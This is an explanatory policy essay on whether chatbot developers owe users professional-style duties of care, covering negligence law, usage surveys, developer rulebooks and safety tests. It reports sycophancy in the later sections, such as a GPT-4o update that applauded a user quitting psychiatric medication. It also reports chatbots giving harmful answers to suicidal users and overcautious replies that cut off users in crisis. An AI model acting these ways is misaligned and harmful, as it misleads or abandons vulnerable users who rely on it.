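# Enforcing professional duties of care on for-profit AI developers

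## Professional duties, and chatbots that people confide in

Doctors, lawyers, psychotherapists and accountants owe legal duties to the people who rely on them. Clients can sue a professional whose carelessness injures them, and a licensing board can suspend or expel an unfit practitioner. No such board oversees the companies that sell AI chatbots, and courts have not settled which duties these companies owe their users. Yet many people now tell chatbots about troubles they might otherwise take to a therapist or a friend. Ethics, negligence law and company law all bear on whether these companies can be bound by duties like those of professionals, above all the duty not to harm.

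A *general-purpose chatbot* is a conversational AI system that a company sells for many uses, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A *companion chatbot*, such as Replika, is designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user. The *developer* is the company that trains, configures and offers the chatbot. *Emotional support* here means talk that a person seeks for comfort or help with distress, whether or not anyone calls it therapy.

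### What sets a profession apart

People rely on professionals for knowledge they lack and cannot acquire in time. Often they cannot tell even afterwards whether the advice was good, because patients can recover after bad treatment and clients can lose cases that their lawyers argued well. People who cannot recognize bad work cannot punish it by going elsewhere, so the usual market pressure is weak. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) describes the rules for professionals as a framework for ensuring that clients still get reliable advice.

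The state forbids people to practise without a licence, which they get by showing competence, typically through a degree, an examination and a period of supervised work. A licensing board can later reprimand them or revoke the licence, often on a complaint alone, even if no patient has been injured.

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and liability for it arises once someone has been injured. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with what competent members of the same profession do, so the profession largely sets its own standard. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most speech from legal penalties, but, as Haupt notes, it gives a professional no defence against a malpractice claim over bad advice. That limit matters for chatbots because their output is words.

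Professionals also owe their clients loyalty. In legal terms they are *fiduciaries*, people who have taken charge of another's interests and must serve those interests loyally and carefully. A lawyer may not act for both sides of a contested divorce, and a therapist may not prolong treatment just to collect fees. Confidentiality is part of this duty. People tell a therapist things they would tell nobody else because the therapist must keep them secret, with narrow exceptions such as danger to life.

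Codes of ethics set out many of these duties, but Haupt observes that such codes tend to be hard to enforce without a binding mechanism behind them. The professions have licensing boards, which can revoke a practitioner's licence. A software company could adopt the psychologists' code, but it has no licence to lose, so it would risk little beyond embarrassment by breaking it.

### The legal vocabulary

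A *duty of care* is a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. People outside the professions owe it too, such as drivers to pedestrians and shopkeepers to customers. *Breach* is conduct that falls short of the care the duty requires. *Causation* is the link between the breach and the injury. The claimant must normally show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the breach made that kind of injury foreseeable. A claimant who proves duty, breach, causation and injury has proved *negligence*.

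The *duty of loyalty* is the part of fiduciary duty that forbids putting one's own interests before those of the person served. An adviser can breach it without being careless, for example by recommending a sound investment and secretly taking a commission on it. *Standing* is the right to bring a particular claim before a court.

Arguments about chatbots often fail to distinguish whether a duty exists, what it requires and who can enforce it. Medical examples show the difference. In most American states, a doctor who overhears a stranger at dinner describing a worrying headache has no duty to say anything. A surgeon whose patient dies during a competent operation owed a duty and met it. A surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient, then notices and removes it before it does any damage, has breached a duty, but the patient has little to sue over and only the licensing board is likely to act.

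Showing that a developer ought to look after distressed users does not establish how much care it owes them or who could take it to court. The developer could still owe them care even if nobody has standing to sue.

### How many people do this

About one American adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support, according to the best recent evidence. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center from February 17 to 23. About half used chatbots. Of these 2,605 people, 20% said they ever used them for emotional support or advice and 8% said, in answer to a separate item, that they did so for companionship. Those shares equal 10% and 4% of all adults. Adults under 30 were about twice as likely as adults overall to use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they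 get emotional support* (2026).

The wording is loose. A single conversation is enough to meet "ever," and "or advice" may include someone who only wanted help with a text message to an estranged sister. Conversely, a person who complains to a chatbot every evening may not consider it support and may answer no.

A poll taken a week later by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, gives some support to Pew's figure. It asked 1,343 US adults about their use of AI over the past year. Sixteen percent had used it for information or advice about their mental health, which includes looking up symptoms. Nine percent, close to Pew's figure, had used it to talk through personal mental health concerns as they would with a companion, which is much closer to confiding. The uninsured were about twice as likely as the insured to have used AI for mental health information or advice (30% against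 14%). Of those who had used it that way, 42% said they later followed up with a mental health professional, so most had no professional afterwards to correct any mistakes the chatbot had made.

A much higher figure, 24%, circulates in policy debates. *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a brief by William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and three co-authors, attributes it to a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. The figure comes from *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Stade, Tait and colleagues, 2025), which asked about general-purpose large language models, the systems on which chatbots run. A later comparison of surveys, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, puts the sample at roughly 1,800. More seriously, the sample may not be representative. Stade and colleagues balanced it by age,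 sex and race, but they warn that it probably contains too many early adopters of technology. Their conservative adjustment gives 13 to 17 million adults, or about 5 to 6% of the adult population. Pew's 10%, which is still more than 25 million people, is the safer figure to use.

Other estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, in which only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those students were also getting help elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that around a third of its respondents had used AI chatbots for emotional support within a year, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology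 and science. "Emotional support" is broader than "mental health support", but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The share is higher still among people who already have a mental health condition. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a survey of 499 such adults in the US, 49% of whom had used large language models for support.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey that also covered young adults, found that 19.2% of respondents had at some point asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those had told no one. This matters for enforcement because, if a conversation goes badly, there may be nobody else who knows it took place.

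Much of this talk happens on products that people got for other reasons. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI, a platform on which users chat with invented characters. Other companion products would need to be far more popular than Character.AI to account for most of the emotional use. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two American consumer groups, points out that people in the British survey most commonly turned to general-purpose chatbots.

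### Why the usual rules miss these products

Professional rules apply when a person practises a profession, has a professional relationship with a client, or claims to treat people. Little about a general-purpose chatbot meets any of these conditions. No clinician takes part in the conversation, so nobody in it has a licence at stake. The developer does not offer diagnosis or treatment as a service, and it makes no therapeutic claim. The absence of a therapeutic claim matters a good deal in medical device law, which depends heavily on the use a maker intends for its product.

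Haupt anticipated part of this problem. When a doctor uses an AI system, the doctor still holds the licence and is responsible for the advice, so the old framework mostly works. It works less well when the system advises people without a professional supervising it, which Haupt could treat as unusual in 2019. Haupt also argued that discipline becomes less effective, because the threat of a sanction makes a human practitioner more careful but has no such effect on a machine-learning system. A board might sanction the programmers instead, but that makes less sense the more the system's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote. Haupt also quotes the law professor Frank Pasquale, who would hold the maker of a device that offers diagnoses to the standard of the physician it replaces. That proposal would not obviously cover a developer whose product offers no diagnoses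 and replaces no particular physician.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI terms that bar users from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in the article, reads this as an open attempt to move as much responsibility as possible onto the user. OpenAI said it had not changed how its models behave, so ChatGPT would go on answering the same questions, on terms less favourable to the user. It is unclear whether the clause covers emotional support, since comforting someone about their marriage does not ordinarily require a licence.

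Hengesbach and Winters stress that conversations with chatbots also lack the confidentiality protection that therapy has. They tested five "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. When asked, all five claimed that the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data with third parties.

Those characters are in one way easier for the law to target, because they claim to be something they are not. Agnew and his co-authors list others, including a Character.AI persona titled "Licensed trauma therapist". Chatbots that make no such claim are harder to regulate. Many of the chatbot bills that American states considered in 2026 were aimed at companion chatbots, which JCOTS defines partly by how their makers market them. Yet JCOTS concluded that for policy purposes there is no meaningful line between a companion chatbot and any other chatbot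 that someone uses for company, since the risks come from the underlying technology and the design. If that is right, a statute that applies only to products sold as companions will not cover many of the conversations it was written for. Ordinary negligence law and consumer protection law remain available, since neither depends on a professional title.

### A test case

Suppose an adult subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot for help with work. Over eight weeks, the user also begins to confide in it about a divorce, and one night writes that they want to die. The company that runs the chatbot earns money from its use, has never called it therapy, and disclaims medical advice in its terms. No clinician has seen any of the conversations.

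The case is deliberately hard for anyone who wants to hold the company responsible. The user is an adult, so the special protections for minors that JCOTS found in ten of the new state laws do not apply. The user was also looking for a work tool and never chose a mental health product. Other facts support holding the company responsible. Eight weeks is long enough for a person to come to rely on the conversations and for signs of trouble to build up in them, even if no employee read them. The company has a financial reason to keep the user talking. And given the last message, it cannot say that the danger was hard to foresee.

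The case stops before the chatbot replies and before anyone knows what the user will do. A licence would have had to take effect before the user signed up, while a negligence suit cannot succeed until someone has been injured. For each mechanism, from the physician's rule against doing harm to the company's own charter, it therefore matters what the company would have to do for this user, who could enforce it, and whether they could act before the user is hurt or only afterwards.

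## Whether "do no harm" can bind a company

### What the rule requires

*Non-maleficence* is the duty not to inflict harm or impose undue risk of harm. It owes its place in modern medical ethics largely to the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, sets it beside respect for autonomy, beneficence and justice. These duties are *prima facie*. According to the University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics*, each one binds unless a stronger duty conflicts with it, and a doctor has to weigh them against the facts of the particular case.

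A ban on all harm would end surgery and chemotherapy. The Ethics Centre reads Beauchamp and Childress as prohibiting only unnecessary or unjustified harm. A doctor must ask whether a treatment's harm is proportionate to its possible benefit, and whether another treatment would bring the same benefit with less harm. A drug that sometimes damages the liver may be acceptable for treating cancer but not for treating a mild rash.

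*Beneficence* is the duty to do good, which includes preventing harm from other sources. In the test case, a reply that listed suicide methods would violate non-maleficence. Helping the user reach a crisis line or a friend is beneficence, which doctors owe their patients much more fully than strangers owe each other. The two duties are harder to separate after the user has confided in the chatbot for eight weeks. A therapist who cut off a client during a crisis would harm them, and a chatbot that ends the conversation with a stock message may do harm in the same way.

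The legal duty of care overlaps with non-maleficence, the ethical duty to do no harm. But a company that released a chatbot knowing it gave suicidal users dangerous advice would violate the ethical duty on the day of release, before anyone had been injured and could sue. The ethical duty has no enforcer until a licensing board, a court or a legislature adopts it.

### The argument from medicine

The argument for applying the clinician's duty to developers is that clinicians have it because their patients are vulnerable, rely on them, and cannot check their work. Many chatbot users are in the same position. Developers therefore owe their users the same duty, and neither profit nor the size of their user base releases them from it.

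*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on chatbots and fiduciary duty, supports the starting point with the example of a physician who owes the patient nothing, so that the patient may face needless operations and expense. That risk is a good reason for a strict duty, but it does not explain the basic duty not to harm others, which everyone has, including toaster manufacturers. The patient's weakness explains why clinicians owe more than this, such as watching for harms the patient cannot see.

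A customer's inability to check the work is also not enough to create a doctor's duties. Most car owners cannot check a mechanic's work, and mechanics are liable for careless repairs without owing anyone a doctor's devotion. Clinicians also accept a person as their patient, and the patient tells them secrets because of this. A developer that disclaims medical advice can reply that it never accepted anyone as a patient. Daniel Solove, a law professor writing for TeachPrivacy, would give that reply less weight because he thinks the law of such relationships is fundamentally about unequal power. On this view, the company's power over the user matters more than its label for the service.

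Solove quotes another law professor, Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Farahany worries that people are moving their trust from accountable institutions to systems whose developers refuse accountability. The user in the test case plainly relies on the chatbot by the last night, but did not in the first week, when they wanted help with work. Most users at any given moment are not confiding in anyone. A clinician knows who the patients are, but a developer can learn that a user has become vulnerable only from the conversation, and only if it has built something to look for the signs.

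Users can judge some of a chatbot's effects, such as whether they feel calmer, but they cannot easily judge whether the conversations are good for them over several months, or whether the company trained the chatbot to help them or to keep them talking. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt argues that the interest in protecting a listener from harmful advice is the same whoever the speaker is. That supports a duty that grows stricter once a user shows distress. It also implies some duty towards all other users, because the company has to look for distress in order to detect it.

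### Profit and clinical judgment

Many people profit from medicine, so profit alone cannot cancel the duty to do no harm. But the two can conflict, and American law adds a safeguard beyond doctors' consciences. Under the *corporate practice of medicine doctrine*, state laws stop companies owned by non-doctors from practising medicine or controlling doctors' clinical judgment. The rationale, according to Oregon Legislature staff, is that physicians may face ethical conflicts and patients may get worse treatment if non-physicians make decisions about care. Most states have some form of the doctrine, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2025). Oregon's dates from 1947, when the state supreme court barred corporations from owning medical practices, practising medicine or employing physicians.

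The doctrine has exceptions. In Oregon, physicians must own the majority of a corporation formed to practise medicine, but hospitals and certain rural clinics are exempt. Investors have also found ways around it, and the Oregon staff cite a 2023 *New England Journal of Medicine* article titled "A Doctrine in Name Only". Hooper Lundy's *Oregon Imposes Major Restrictions on PC-MSO Models (SB 951)* (2025) describes the "friendly physician" model, in which a professional corporation runs the medical practice while a separate management company supplies management and often technology. Management companies are lawful in themselves, and O'Melveny, another law firm, notes that litigation is testing how far their services can go before they interfere with a doctor's judgment. But a company that runs the schedule, the billing and the software may have most of the control that ownership would give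 it.

California and Oregon both tightened their rules in 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025) bars private equity groups and hedge funds involved with a medical or dental practice from deciding which diagnostic tests are appropriate, when to refer a patient, or how many patients a doctor sees in a given period. It also bars them from hiring or firing doctors on grounds of clinical competence. The bill voids contract terms that give investors these powers, as well as terms in their management contracts that stop doctors from commenting on the quality of care or on the investors' "revenue-increasing strategies". The state Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, so enforcement does not depend on an injured patient coming forward.

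The California statute applies only to private equity groups and hedge funds, whereas the state medical board's guidance covers every unlicensed person or company (Sidley, 2025). Investors may still advise on matters such as equipment and billing if the doctor keeps the final say. Oregon's Senate Bill 951 is aimed at the management companies themselves, and Hooper Lundy counts digital health companies among its targets. The bill's main restrictions took effect in January 2026 for arrangements made after June 9, 2025, and older arrangements have until January 2029 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill*, 2025).

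None of this applies to the company in the test case, which runs no medical practice and has no clinicians in the conversation. But it shows that legislators have treated the profit motive as a reason to keep owners from making certain decisions, not as an excuse for a weaker duty. The decisions on California's list have counterparts at a chatbot company, such as when the chatbot should refer a user to a crisis line and how far to tune it for longer sessions. In a medical practice, a licensed doctor makes the equivalent decisions and the investor must not interfere, whereas the people who make them at the chatbot company may report to executives whose job is to increase revenue.

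A legislature could protect a developer's safety staff in a similar way. It could forbid commercial managers to overrule them on suicide safeguards and void any contract that stops them from speaking publicly about the product. The history of the friendly physician suggests that some companies would then appoint safety staff who were only nominally independent.

### Many users, one policy

A company's scale is a harder problem for "do no harm" than its profit motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million users tell a chatbot in one year that they are in serious distress, and that 100 of them would die by suicide. As a safeguard, engineers propose that the chatbot give a crisis number and decline to continue at any sign of suicidal thinking. Most users stay, and some of them call the number. Others find the response cold, stop using the chatbot and talk to nobody.

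| Users | Number | Deaths without the safeguard | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who stay | 800,000 | 80 | 50 |
| Those who leave | 200,000 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 |

A company that looks at the whole population turns the safeguard on because it means 20 fewer deaths. A clinician, however, has a duty to each patient. The safeguard raises the risk for a patient who walks out from 100 in a million to 150, and if the clinician knew that a particular patient would walk out, the benefit to other patients would not justify using it. A clinician can avoid the dilemma by treating the two kinds of patient differently, which a uniform safeguard does not allow.

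The company doesn't necessarily wrong the people who leave. Before anyone knows who will leave, the safeguard cuts the average user's risk from 100 in a million to 80, so each user has reason to want it. Public health officials reason the same way about vaccines that very rarely cause serious injury. This justification weakens once the company can tell who is likely to leave. Suppose the users who leave have often mentioned a bad experience with a crisis line. The company could then design a different response for them. If it sends the standard message anyway, it fails the medical test of a less harmful alternative, because it exposes them to a harm it knows how to avoid.

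Anthropic reasons similarly about its chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, includes an exercise in which Claude imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and looks for the best response to all of them. The reason given is that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". One example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, which most people would ask out of curiosity or caution. The method also works for messages about despair, although there the person most at risk is the one writing. A chatbot can also take account of the earlier conversation, so its policy need not be as crude as the invented safeguard.

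Because of the company's scale, a single death is also weak evidence that it did anything wrong. A clinician with 100 patients at the risk in this example would expect one suicide in a century, while the company would expect 80 a year even under the better policy. To judge the company's conduct, an outsider would need to know which alternatives it tested and what happened to the users who left.

That information is hard to get, even for the company. Its records cover only the people who keep using the chatbot, so they don't show whether someone who leaves recovers or dies. If the safeguard caused 40 extra deaths among those who left, rather than 10, total deaths would rise from 100 to 110. The company also loses money when users leave, so an executive who objects that a safeguard will drive people away may be raising a real clinical concern, a commercial one, or both.

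### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Even if developers owe the duty, it may not change what they do. Mittelstadt (2019) made the best-known argument for that doubt in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had found that many resembled the four principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that those principles work in medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacked: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

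Doctors share the aim of protecting patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient first. Mittelstadt argues that AI development has no equivalent of the patient and that companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Hospitals also need money, but they work under regulations meant to stop them from putting it ahead of patients. This difference had hardly changed by 2026. A developer can become a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must balance other interests against those of shareholders, but a duty to balance users' interests is weaker than a duty to put users first.

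Medicine has also had a long time to make mistakes and write rules in response. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and have no common account of good practice. Mittelstadt found the codes of the two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, short and theoretical. Large teams build systems whose effects they may never see, and they can rarely trace a fault to one person.

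Developers have made some progress on norms since 2019. They have published detailed rules for conversations with suicidal users, and OpenAI had the American Psychological Association review an early draft of its principles for users under 18. But each developer still writes its own rules and can point to them if accused of negligence, whereas a doctor would be judged by the standards of the whole profession.

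Methods have changed the most since 2019, when Mittelstadt found ways to bring ethical questions into the design process but none that could build a particular value into a product or measure how well the product reflected it. Developers now train models to follow written principles and test the results. With *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI released a set of test scenarios based on its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, and reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

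OpenAI concedes that training cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the rules. The company also writes the rules, designs the test and scores the results. A high score shows that the chatbot gave the approved kind of answer, but not whether distressed users did better, which a clinical trial would have to measure.

Accountability matters most for enforcement, and Mittelstadt's point about it largely stands. The ACM and the IEEE can only expel members, who can keep working because software engineers in most places need no licence. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes in general found that simply having one made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their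 culture. Since 2019, however, users' families have begun to sue chatbot companies.

Mittelstadt proposed licences for developers of high-risk systems and argued that AI ethics should address businesses as well as individuals. The second proposal suits chatbots because a chatbot's reply to someone who wants to die depends on training data, test results, product goals and release dates, and no single engineer controls all of these. A duty that bound only engineers would not cover the executives who set the product goals.

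### Duties that developers write for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that cover much of what a clinician's duty would require in the test case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbids the company's models to encourage or enable self-harm, and neither users nor businesses that build on the models can switch that rule off. It also says the models should respond to both indirect and explicit signs of suicidal intent, and should always advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent.

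OpenAI also rejects the purely defensive reply. If a user writes that they may kill themselves, its examples of wrong answers include changing the subject, and opening with "I am not a therapist" and referring the user to a hotline. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings, offer crisis resources and stay in the conversation. But this fuller guidance on mental health ranks below the ban on encouraging self-harm, and a user or a business customer can explicitly override it.

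*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, pays more attention to effects over weeks or months. It asks Claude to consider the user's long-term flourishing and to avoid fostering reliance that is not in the person's genuine interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. The document warns that training Claude to always recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. It also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and the invented users who left after a cold response are an example of why.

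Both companies also address the conflict with profit. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. A lawyer would recognise these statements as close to a duty of loyalty.

Some passages in these documents reflect the interests of business. One of the three goals OpenAI sets out at the start of the Model Spec is to maintain its figurative "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. Anthropic says that if a business has set Claude up as a coding assistant and a user brings up suicide, Claude should probably follow safe messaging guidelines, because breaking them would likely embarrass the business. The instruction is right, and elsewhere Anthropic bases such behaviour on care for the user, but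 a clinician would not give embarrassment as the reason.

Critics have also objected that the language is vague. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, published by the Integrity Institute, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Anthropic currently decides what counts as a user's "genuine interest" and can change that definition.

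An injured user normally cannot base a lawsuit on Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. To enforce a promise as a contract, the user would usually have to show that the company made it as part of their agreement, which is normally the terms of service. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI calls the Spec a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and they expect the text to change in important ways. A company also does not generally commit a legal wrong just by breaking its own internal rules.

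The documents could still matter in other kinds of lawsuit. Consumer-protection law covers false claims about safety, and in a negligence case a claimant could offer the Model Spec as evidence that OpenAI knew about a danger and had worked out how to respond to it. Using published rules this way would help injured users, but it would also give companies a reason to write vaguer ones.

Suppose the company in the test case had published rules like these, and its chatbot answered the last message with a list of methods. If the user then came to harm, the family could point to the exact rule the chatbot broke, but they would still have to prove negligence to win damages.

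## What is known about harm and benefit from chatbot support

A duty of care covers harm that a careful party could foresee. A chatbot developer's ability to foresee harm depends on what it knows about its users and about how its chatbot answers them. Developers know a good deal about both, but they and everyone else know far less about how users fare afterwards.

### What developers see in their own data

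In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table shows these estimates, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. By September 2026 OpenAI's products together reached more than a billion people a week, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* by Friar (2026), the company's finance chief.

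| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same since 2025, which may be wrong. Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows do not add up to a total.

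OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of trouble, had outside clinicians review them, and used an automated system to flag conversations that matched. Many of such a system's flags are wrong when the thing it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of every million users are at risk. A system that finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people. But its figure for suicidal planning leaves out people who only hint at it. The true number could be well above or below 1.2 million.

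The estimates show that OpenAI knows some ChatGPT users are suicidal, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone so. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them each week.

Anthropic has published comparable figures for Claude, although they are for conversations rather than people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In about one conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. In about one in 1,300, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information.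 The AI ratings were within one step of the human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four steps.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, because people seldom return to tell a chatbot that it misled them. Potentially harmful conversations were more common among users who seemed more vulnerable. This could mean that chatbots give vulnerable people worse answers, or just that vulnerable people raise subjects on which chatbots can more easily give bad answers.

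People read very few of these conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Automated systems detect a single alarming message more easily than danger that builds up slowly. In 2026 OpenAI reported on "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with or without the summaries. If that holds up, the safeguard does little to make ChatGPT less popular, and a company would find it hard to justify leaving it out on commercial grounds.

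The company in the test case could therefore have foreseen, before this user signed up, that some customers would tell its chatbot they wanted to die. It is less clear that the company could have noticed this user getting worse over the eight weeks.

### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Much of the best-known evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues used clinical guidelines to define what a good therapist does, then sent chatbots messages showing signs of suicidal thinking, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one message, the user mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges in New York. At least one commercial chatbot expressed sympathy and named a bridge. The general-purpose models,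 including GPT-4o, answered appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists who saw the same messages. Chatbots sold or presented as therapists did so only about half the time.

Testing a model with a single message can show whether it notices a hint, but not how it handles an hour of conversation. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University had seven trained peer counsellors hold sessions with models instructed to act as cognitive behavioural therapists. Three licensed psychologists then searched simulated sessions for breaches of professional ethics. The team described 15 kinds of risk, including reinforcing a user's false beliefs, imitating empathy the model does not have, and mishandling crises. The study had no human comparison group and did not measure how often these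 problems occur in ordinary use.

OpenAI's own tests show fast improvement. On a set of hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the kind of answer OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, and the October version did so 92% of the time. On suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail on, so these scores don't represent everyday use. It also estimated that unsatisfactory answers about suicide in real traffic had fallen by 65%, but did not give the starting rate. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 91% is hard to interpret.

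The low August score is relevant to foreseeability because OpenAI, which built this test in the autumn, could probably have built it in the spring. OpenAI deployed the improved version on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so people used the weaker one for about seven weeks.

Long conversations have been a weak point. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations on the subject. The previous model, Opus 4.1, had scored 97.2% and 56%, so testing it only on single messages would have missed this weakness. The longer test is the relevant one for the test case because the user has been talking to the chatbot for eight weeks.

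Outside testers still find serious failures. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts sent from teenage test accounts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers that August. In the new mode, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but alerts to parents mostly failed. Testers wrote about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and none of these accounts triggered an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations.

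OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The institute belongs to the children's media group Common Sense Media and takes money from philanthropy and industry, including the makers of some products it tests. Its result and OpenAI's 91% do not contradict each other, because they come from different prompts, definitions of a good answer and models a year apart. But a court should want to see both a developer's results and an outsider's, since they can differ this much for the same company's product.

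Nobody has shown that any clinical test of a general-purpose chatbot predicts what happens to high-risk people who use it, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites work in which models did well on suicide-related questions when risk was very high or very low, but departed from experts' judgment in between. The test-case user was probably in that middle range for most of the eight weeks, up to the last night.

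### Why chatbots agree too much

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. A sycophantic chatbot may flatter users, agree with a one-sided story, or give up a correct answer when the user objects. This is a nuisance for someone asking about a spreadsheet, but it can be dangerous for someone who believes that their family is plotting against them or that nobody would miss them.

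It comes partly from training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The developer then collects people's judgments of its answers, either by asking them to choose between two answers or by counting ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The developer uses these judgments to train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict which answers people will like, and adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

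People like agreement somewhat more than it deserves, and training a chatbot can magnify this bias. Suppose that people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equally good answers 60% of the time. A chatbot trained to maximize predicted approval will learn to flatter nearly always, unless something else in the training restrains it, because the flattering answer has the higher expected score every time.

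On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. Users were soon posting examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small-scale comparison liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

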